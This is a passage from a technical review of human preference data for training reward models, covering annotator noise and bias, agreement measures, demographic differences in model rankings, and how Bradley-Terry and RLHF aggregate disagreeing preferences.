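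Defenders of the standard model can also reply that people without preferences cause limited error. Bradley-Terry fits someone who picks at random perfectly by giving both responses the same score. If a fifth of all answers were coin flips, true win rates of 73.1% and 88.1% would become 68.5% and 80.5%. The responses would stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores would shrink.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who carefully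 separates mild prompts from severe ones can therefore count as inconsistent. Changing the circumstances in which people rate, while keeping the content fixed, gives better evidence of bias.

### Order, wording and recent tasks

*PRISM-X* randomised where each model appeared on the screen, so every position should have won 25% of the time. The last position won 28.6%, and the other three won between 23.2% and 24.1%. In Bradley-Terry terms, appearing last instead of first added about 0.17 to a model's score. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants and ranked the same conversations, it had a much larger bias in the opposite direction, choosing the first position 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. An LLM judge's position bias is therefore a poor guide to people's position bias.

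Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a similar tilt in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators compared the HelpSteer2 responses directly. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. They may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would separate these explanations. It would also keep a small order effect from changing the measured win rate much. With an effect of 0.17, a true win rate of 73.1% would appear as 73.0%.

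Wording effects are harder to remove by randomisation. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent, and found that a person's two ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For the pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people showed such a gap, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual shifts mostly cancelled out. For the pair about overriding a reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a difference that adding annotators would not remove. But some annotators may have seen a real difference in danger, since one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

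*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared preference ratings for text and audio and found smaller margins between responses in audio. A cut-off for ties chosen for text could therefore count some audio preferences as ties.

The items an annotator has just judged may also affect their next answer. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row. This is one person's remark about a different task, but a similar effect in preference annotation would make the errors in neighbouring comparisons correlated.

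Fatigue could link them as well. To measure it, researchers would need to show the same pairs early in the session to some people and late to others. *PRISM-X* sessions averaged 52 minutes, with topics in random order, so researchers could at least use the released data to check whether people's rankings and ratings agree less towards the end.

### Error bars when noise is shared

Independent noise only makes data collection more expensive. The error in an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however inconsistent each annotator is.

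If noise is linked within each annotator, extra comparisons from the same people eventually stop helping. For $J$ annotators who each make $m$ comparisons, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors by the same person, the formula for clustered samples used earlier gives an effective number of independent comparisons of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho}<\frac{J}{\rho}$$

With 20 annotators and a correlation of 0.05, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 400. If these annotators supplied 100,000 comparisons, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, but the correct margin would be about 4.9 points.

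Sample-size guarantees fail in the same way. In a bound such as Zhu and colleagues' $\sqrt{d/n}$, the relevant $n$ is closer to $n_{\text{eff}}$, so the error levels off unless the developer recruits more annotators. Clustered standard errors, which *PRISM-X* uses, can correct the error bars for correlation within groups, but they can't recover the lost precision.

An effect that pushes all annotators in the same direction is worse, because more data doesn't reduce it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response won 53.3% of the 7,118 pairs with an overall preference, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 52.1% to 54.4%. If reading order alone caused this preference for the second response, the true rate would be 50%, which is outside the interval, and a larger dataset would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

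Checking that results can be reproduced may not reveal inconsistent individual choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in language model responses, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and compared the results. Reliability was 0.975 with labelled adverts and 0.966 with unlabelled ones, so average preferences can be very stable even if individual choices aren't. The benchmark randomised the order of the responses, which guards against position bias. But both halves came from the same interface, so any bias from its wording would have affected them equally.

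## Do different annotators share one set of preferences?

Under annotator homogeneity, annotators share one set of preferences but can still choose different responses, because each choice has its own noise. Testing the assumption therefore requires checking whether annotators disagree with each other more than noise can explain.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the rest. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, two annotators checked the test materials and agreed on one of the checks 97.75% of the time. But both gave the same answer almost every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

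$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example kappa is −0.010, slightly worse than chance.

When annotators choose between two responses and pick each position equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36. If they can also declare a tie and use all three answers equally often, chance agreement drops to 33%, and the same 68% gives a kappa of 0.52. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and how ties were handled. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, also recommends reporting confidence intervals and how annotators were assigned to items.

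Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, for the two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. They also count "diverging" pairs, where annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more labels per pair, with 25 people judging each of 500 pairs for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of requests with no single correct answer.

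| Dataset | People per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% of pairs diverging |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Equal scores count as a tie | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% of pairs diverging |
| Infinity-Chat | 25 | Allowed | Votes widely spread on many pairs |
| HH-RLHF | 1 | Not applicable | Impossible to calculate |
| PRISM | 1 | Equal ratings possible | Impossible to calculate, except where responses happen to recur |

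Annotator agreement is low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The difference in agreement between the two datasets could come from the annotators, the prompts or the form of the question. MultiPref annotators compared responses directly, while HelpSteer2 annotators scored each one.

### Disagreement that noise can explain

The repeated choices in the previous section suggested that a person picks their more likely answer about 80% of the time, if all pairs are equally hard. Four people who each chose A with probability 80% would be unanimous only 41% of the time ($0.8^4+0.2^4$) and would split on the other 59% of pairs, even with identical tastes. MultiPref's 39% isn't directly comparable because it leaves out the mildest splits, but a rate of that size doesn't prove that tastes differ.

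The right comparison is between how often people agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. Suppose annotator $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$, and all choices are independent. Then, for any pair of responses,

$$\text{self-agreement}-\text{agreement between people}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where the variance is taken across annotators. Under homogeneity everyone has the same $p_i$, so the difference is zero however low the two rates are. If people agreed with themselves 68% of the time and with each other 60% of the time, the variance would be 0.04. Half the annotators might choose A 92% of the time and the other half 52% of the time. (People who remember their first answer will agree with themselves too often, which exaggerates the difference.)

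Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 has the repeated judgments by the same annotator that this comparison needs. The closest equivalent is the set of similarity ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected. When annotators rated the same pair twice, none of the 24 repeated ratings changed by more than one point, but ratings by different annotators were within one point of each other only 81.5% of the time. If each repeated rating also had an 81.5% chance of being within one point of the original, all 24 would be that close less than 1% of the time. Annotators therefore probably applied different standards of similarity, although the repeated pairs may have been easier to rate, and the ratings measured similarity rather than preference.

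In PRISM, the scores for identical responses also suggest that annotators' preferences really differ, because scores from different participants were much further apart than scores from the same participant. But some of that gap must come from how people use the slider, since one person's 60 can mean the same as another's 85.

With few annotators, chance can also look like a plurality of views. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, and on 79% of prompts a majority accepted at least two responses. They argue that training on a single winner discards valid alternatives, such as dating Malaysia's independence to 1957 or to 1963. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance,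 a majority would accept two or more responses on about 80% of prompts. The acceptance rate alone can therefore explain the 79% figure, which doesn't show that groups of participants held different views.

The Malaysian study does reveal a weakness of forced choices. Two people who find both A and B acceptable may pick different ones when they have to choose, and the dataset will then record a disagreement that doesn't exist. Some annotators may also have no stable preference to report, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

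### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines the content of contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 random diverging examples each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and drew up ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then classified 50 new examples from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

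| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
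| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes rather than their mistakes. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Some people could plausibly prefer the short answer consistently.

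But the classification has no comparison group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for causes only in pairs that annotators disagreed on, and responses often differ in length even when everyone agrees. If 40% of the pairs they agreed on also differed markedly in length, length would not explain the disagreement. Tracking individual annotators across pairs would be a stronger test.

The table shows how much the type of disagreement depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and disputes over safety and the wording of refusals are common in its sample but absent from HelpSteer2's. A developer who measured agreement on HelpSteer2 could conclude that annotators share a view of refusals, even though they had rarely been asked to judge one.

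### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model that captured disagreement would give the two responses in a contested pair nearly equal scores, so they checked whether scores were closer together on contested pairs than on agreed ones.

They found that the gap between the models' scores for the two responses was about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones. One test used the size of this gap to identify pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions (11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2). The test measures how often a contested pair gets a smaller gap than an uncontested one, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training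 on every annotator's label didn't help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

This test is somewhat harsh because the uncontested pairs include those that most annotators called a tie. A good model should give these pairs a small gap too, which lowers its score on the test. The average gaps look better for at least one model, which was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. The contested pairs were about halfway between the other two groups, so its gaps reflected some of the disagreement.

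Some disagreement is predictable from the text. When the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each response rather than a single score, the best versions scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2 at finding contested pairs. On MultiPref, the best version also predicted individual preferences as accurately as the single-score models. The models' ability to find contested pairs is evidence that disagreement isn't random across pairs. It doesn't prove that people have different tastes, since people with identical tastes would also split more often when two responses are close in quality.

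An LLM judge named a winner about as often in MultiPref's contested pairs (73.8%) as in its agreed ones (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it did so less often in contested pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%). When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request that looked harmful, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time. These results are about LLM judges and add no evidence on how much people differ.

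Later work with denser data supports the main finding. Infinity-Chat has 25 votes per pair, which let Jiang and colleagues identify contested pairs far more reliably than four votes would. They compared the human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. All three types tracked the average human rating less well on pairs where people disagreed. However, some of this drop is arithmetical. The average preference on a contested pair is usually close to zero, so there is little variation across a set of contested pairs, and correlations fall even if the model is no worse.

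### HUMAINE: 50,769 votes

HUMAINE is a much larger study by Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants. People in the UK and US send the same messages to two anonymous models, on a topic of their choice, then compare them on four qualities and overall. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who all work at Prolific, describe the method and an earlier run with 28 models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). Prolific also supplied the participants. Its report *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive (non-tied) votes from 23,707 people on 51 models, up to June 2026.

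Prolific concludes that when people pick a winner, they mostly agree on which response is better. It infers this from the finding that knowing who is voting barely helps to predict the vote. It couldn't measure agreement directly, because everyone had their own conversation and no two people judged the same pair of responses. Features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and how well the response met the person's goal, predicted the winner about 66% of the time. Giving an LLM judge the person's own past reasoning changed accuracy by about one point, and sorting people into hidden groups with different preferences didn't help at all.

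The failure to predict individual differences in taste is weak evidence that they don't exist. Information about the person should have helped more if tastes differed greatly, but the average participant cast only about two decisive votes, which reveal very little about someone's taste. Just 2,386 people made five or more comparisons.

People may be more predictable than the 66% accuracy suggests. In the earlier run, an algorithm chose the pairs of models whose outcome was most uncertain, which makes winners harder to predict. If the newer run did the same, accuracy would be higher on randomly chosen pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two reward models predicted 77% and 80% of choices in another set of human preferences, but this is only a loose comparison because the prompts and voters were different. Prolific says the unexplained 34% could be a real signal that it can't yet extract or inconsistency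 within each person. It plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice to find out.

Prolific also sees support for the limit in a separate statistical analysis, where a single factor explained 65% of the variation in people's five ratings. It says the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence, but there is no reason for a share of variance, which starts from 0%, to equal a prediction accuracy, which starts from 50%.

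These caveats matter more because Prolific has a commercial interest in the finding that nobody can fully predict human judgments. It doesn't release the conversations, so outside researchers can't check whether better features would exceed 66%.

### Demographics that explain 1% and still move rankings

Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This figure covers several measurements. For example, demographic group predicts about 1% of how much people write in optional comments, and it is almost unrelated to whether someone's overall vote matched their ratings on the four qualities (Cramér's V was about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1). Prolific later uses the 1% figure to say that age or country can't predict how someone will vote, which is a different claim from the one about how people judge.

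Groups still rank models differently. In the June 2026 data, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. In the earlier run, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

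Sampling noise also changes ranks, but it probably doesn't explain the effect of age. Each demographic group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so noise alone should have changed ranks by similar amounts for age, politics and ethnicity.

A small individual effect and a visible group effect are compatible. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time among younger people and 45% of the time among older people, and the two groups are equally large. The share of variance in votes that age group explains is

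$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.5\times 0.5}=1\%$$

Knowing someone's age group would raise the accuracy of predicting their vote only from 50% to 55%. But the two groups rank the models in opposite orders, and with 2,000 votes from each group, the ten-point difference between them would be more than six times its standard error. When many models have similar scores, a difference of a few points can move a model several places.

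So demographic data can be nearly useless for personalising a model but still matter for deciding which of two closely matched models to release. The example also shows that two groups can rank the models in opposite orders even though people disagree across groups only slightly more often than within them. A younger and an older person would agree on the winner 49.5% of the time, against 50.5% for two people from the same group.

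### Judgement archetypes

Prolific argues that people differ mainly in judgement style. It sorted votes into "archetypes" by how the four detailed ratings related to the overall choice. In a sweep (42% of votes), the ratings all favoured the winner, with at most one tie. In a focus (41%), only some ratings favoured the winner and the rest were tied. In a flip (17%), at least one rating favoured the loser. For the pairs of models compared most often, the share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between archetypes, much more than between demographic groups.

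Prolific calculates these archetypes from the votes, so they can't be causes of the votes. Prolific accepts that an archetype describes a judgement rather than predicting it. Sorting the votes by archetype could produce a gap even if all voters were identical. For example, each voter might happen to notice only a difference in style in half of the comparisons, and only a difference in accuracy in the other half. If model A won 80% of the style comparisons and 40% of the accuracy comparisons, there would be a 40-point gap between "style" votes and "accuracy" votes.

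The 9,681 people with at least two comparisons repeated an archetype 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. This could reflect a stable way of weighing qualities, or a habit in filling in the form, such as ticking the same model in every row. The evidence is clearer that people differ in how readily they declare a tie. Using a person's voting history to predict whether they would call a tie raised the score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. A theorem that excludes ties does not account for this difference, which affects whose votes remain in the data.

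### Countries and groups

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sought out disagreement by asking participants to talk about their values and controversial subjects. They ranked the 21 models separately for each region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places in the US, llama-7b fell seven in Asia and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. But they also found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings, with any of the top ten models likely to do well. At least 600 of PRISM's 1,500 participants came from the UK and US samples, so other regions had few people each, and some of the movement must be chance. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset on values in different countries, also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity in values.

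Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's top choice at most 45% of the time when shown with three random others. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% could also arise if everyone shared the same scores for the models. Under the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to four options, a model that beats each of three equally scored rivals 71% of the time would get 45% of first choices.

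For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four responses to each. Three responses represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular values, and the fourth was Llama's default response. The researchers placed each person on the dimension by averaging the positions of the responses that person chose. They found wide variation within every country but very similar distributions across countries, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

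The variation within countries is less certain than it seems. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two main value dimensions, and the main analysis left out choices of the default response, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the prompts were evenly divided between the dimensions, a typical American's position on each rests on about three choices. With so few choices, even people who chose at random would vary widely, with 37% landing at least two-thirds of the way towards one end and another 37% towards the other. The researchers could check for stable differences by testing whether people's positions on half the prompts predict their positions on the rest.

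The similarity between countries is more reliable, since random choices mostly cancel out in a sample of 3,000, but it applies only to the value dimensions. The share of choices for the default response ranged from 61% in the US to 35% in India, so the countries differed in how much they liked a typical model's answer. The languages also differed, so this is hard to attribute to taste alone.

### Where homogeneity is a fair approximation

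PRISM's opening survey suggests that people agree more about wanting a language model to be accurate and helpful than about wanting it to reflect their own values. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Their average rating for reflecting their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Homogeneity is therefore most plausible when one response is clearly more accurate or useful than the other. HUMAINE also supports this, because the winner was much easier to predict when the measured difference in quality was large.

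A single set of preferences also approximates the average values of different countries reasonably well on everyday requests, at least in the five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed. A developer who pooled votes from those countries on productivity tips would probably lose little information about national values.

The assumption is much less safe for religion, politics and other contested subjects. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly the same question, "Does God exist?", and Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted even when the prompt was held fixed. The assumption is also doubtful for refusals, and for length and format when two responses are otherwise equally good. In these cases, a 60–40 vote may come from two groups with opposite preferences, and collecting more votes will measure the split more precisely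 but won't reduce the disagreement.

Even where the approximation is good, it may fail for close comparisons. A difference of a few percentage points between age groups hardly matters when one model wins 80% of the time, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

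## What does one reward model learn from people who disagree?

Developers usually fit one reward model to all annotators' comparisons, even when the annotators disagree because their tastes differ. The model's scores may then match nobody's preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss determines what the scores measure.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose a prompt has several responses, each with its own adjustable score. Annotators compare $a$ with $b$ $n_{ab}$ times, and $a$ wins a share $p_{ab}$ of them. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so each comparison contributes to the slope of the loss in $r_a$ the predicted probability that $a$ wins, minus 1 if it did win. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero:

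$$\sum_{b\neq a} n_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a} n_{ab}\,p_{ab}$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually won. The two are equal for every response, even when Bradley-Terry describes the choices badly.

Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often. If $a$ scores higher than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ wins more than half of their direct comparisons and does better than $b$ against every other response, so it predicts more total wins for $a$. Since predicted and observed totals match, $a$ must have won more often. The scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, which is the Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model,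 such as who the annotator is.

The Borda order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, the other 40% rank them B > C > A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the fitted model ranks B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. The fitted rates are wrong for every pair, but A's two win rates still add up to 120% in both columns.

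Under the Borda rule, annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

The order also depends on which pairs the developer chooses to collect. In the same example, A moves ahead of B once annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) checks how often this could happen, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It estimates each political group's scores for the answer options, then calculates Borda scores under different sampling schemes. Changing the scheme could change the order of the options for 306 questions (20%) and the top option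 for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. The survey answers came from real people, but the paper calculates the comparisons from a model of choice.

The theorem applies only loosely to real reward models, because they don't have a separate adjustable score for each response. In a linear model, the prediction errors must instead cancel out for each feature when each comparison is weighted by the difference in that feature between the two responses. Most prompts also have only two responses, so the Borda score is one pair's win rate. Any further averaging happens across similar responses to different prompts.

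*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, at the RLHF solution, the effects on average welfare of giving slightly more weight to each data source average to zero across sources. If the weights maximized average welfare, each of these effects would be zero. RLHF can therefore reach a solution even if more data from one group would raise average welfare and more data from another would lower it.

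### Votes and the strength of preferences

Suppose 60% of users gain 0.1 units of utility from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 1 unit. Average utility is 0.34 units higher with B, but A wins 60% of the votes if everyone always chooses the response they prefer.

Noisy choices can reverse this result. Let each user choose A with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is that user's utility gain from A and $\beta$ is the sharpness of their choices. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of KL divergence in the RLHF objective.)

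| Sharpness $\beta$ | A's share among the 60% | A's share among the 40% | A's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 37.6% |
| 10 | 73.1% | under 0.1% | 43.9% |
| 16.1 | 83.3% | under 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 30 | 95.3% | under 0.1% | 57.2% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

B wins the pooled vote until $\beta$ passes about 16. Noise helps B because people with weak preferences vote inconsistently and partly cancel each other out, while people with strong preferences rarely do. When $\beta d$ is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight and $\sigma(\beta d)\approx\frac12+\frac{\beta d}{4}$. The pooled win rate is then about one half plus $\beta/4$ times the average utility difference, so counting votes measures average utility. As $\beta$ grows, the curve flattens for the 40%, whose votes can't become any more lopsided, while the 60% keep becoming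 more decisive.

Even when the fit ranks A and B correctly, it can get the size of the gap between them wrong. At $\beta=5$, A's share of 37.6% is what Bradley-Terry would predict if every user preferred B by 0.10 units, but the average preference for B is 0.34 units. With a KL penalty, the trained model depends on the size of this gap, so the model would favour B less than average utility warrants.

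Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted order does match average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. That condition fails when a response matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which does serious harm to the students who need them.

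No algorithm can fix this in general using only anonymous comparisons. If the 60% gained 1 unit from A and the 40% lost 0.1, perfectly consistent users would cast the same votes as before, but average utility would favour A. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to any continuous link function, so noise can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

Their example of how mediocre responses can win also shows how small the effect can be. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, another third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda score. However, given the example's utilities, medium summaries win by only 50.3% to 49.7%.

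Whether average utility is the right goal is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question.

### An experiment with mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context using HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on both gets no information about whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers tested such models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful one.

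They also tried a remedy called distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, while the categorical version predicts probabilities for fixed score levels. A cautious system can then judge each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
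|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. DPL helped only when combined with the cautious rule, and both DPL models did worse than the standard one when judged by average scores. The categorical version with the cautious rule reduced the rate to 13.4%, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower than the standard model's.

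DPL also detected that the data was mixed. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the normal-distribution version of DPL, this share was 89% on helpfulness labels, 77% on harmlessness labels and 53% on both together. For the categorical version, it was 63%, 53% and 41%. The two versions differ so much that the absolute figures mean little, but in both, the share fell when the labels were combined.

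This evidence comes from human choices, but the workers disagreed because their instructions gave them two different questions to answer. That should be much easier to detect than a difference in taste between people answering the same question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict ranges of scores on ordinary annotator disagreement, and the best ones identified contested pairs only moderately well. DPL's loss also treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws from their ranges, but the same person judges both, and someone who cares about safety will tend to score the safe response higher and the harmful one lower.

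### How much average utility can a method lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities and a shared sharpness $\beta$. The number of comparisons grows without limit, so any remaining loss is due to information missing from the comparisons, not to a shortage of data.

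They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta=5$ this is about 2.5. A population that comes close to the limit has a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose about 2.47% of users get utility 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. The minority's share is chosen so that every pair of responses splits the vote exactly 50–50, so no method can tell from the votes which response is A. But A's average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of every other response. With many responses to choose from, a method that guesses will almost always miss A.

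The formula measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. At $\beta=5$, the curve's slope is 1.25 per unit of utility at a utility difference of 0, but averages only 0.49 between 0 and the maximum difference of 1. Weak preferences can therefore move the vote up to 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average. Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion bound that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL constraint. Without one, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that bound.

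| Sharpness $\beta$ | Unavoidable distortion, matched by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst-case distortion lies between the two columns. For large $\beta$, it is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the unavoidable level. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

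### Why a KL constraint can make RLHF worse

A KL constraint can force RLHF to choose between responses that the reward model has put in the wrong order. In an example with three responses and $\beta=5$, 95% of users get a utility of 1 from C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B. The other 5% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.05 for B, and A wins 69% of direct comparisons with B.

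Now suppose C appears in the data 100 times as often as A or B. Almost every comparison involving A or B is against C, which usually wins. B beats C 5.6% of the time, because a few people strongly prefer it, while A beats C 4.2% of the time. The fit has to match these totals, so it gives B the higher score. Direct comparisons between A and B are too rare to correct this.

This does no harm if the trained model can give C, the best response. But if the reference model gives A and B half the time each, and C so rarely that the KL constraint keeps it rare, training moves probability from A to B. A model that always gave B would have an average utility of 0.05, while the same KL divergence would have allowed 0.19, or 3.8 times as much. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the 69% directly, however rare those comparisons are.

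Gölz and colleagues construct similar cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large at any fixed $\beta$, because the sampling scheme can determine which responses each one is compared with. Real datasets, including HH-RLHF and PRISM, often don't draw the responses independently. Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes, and it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

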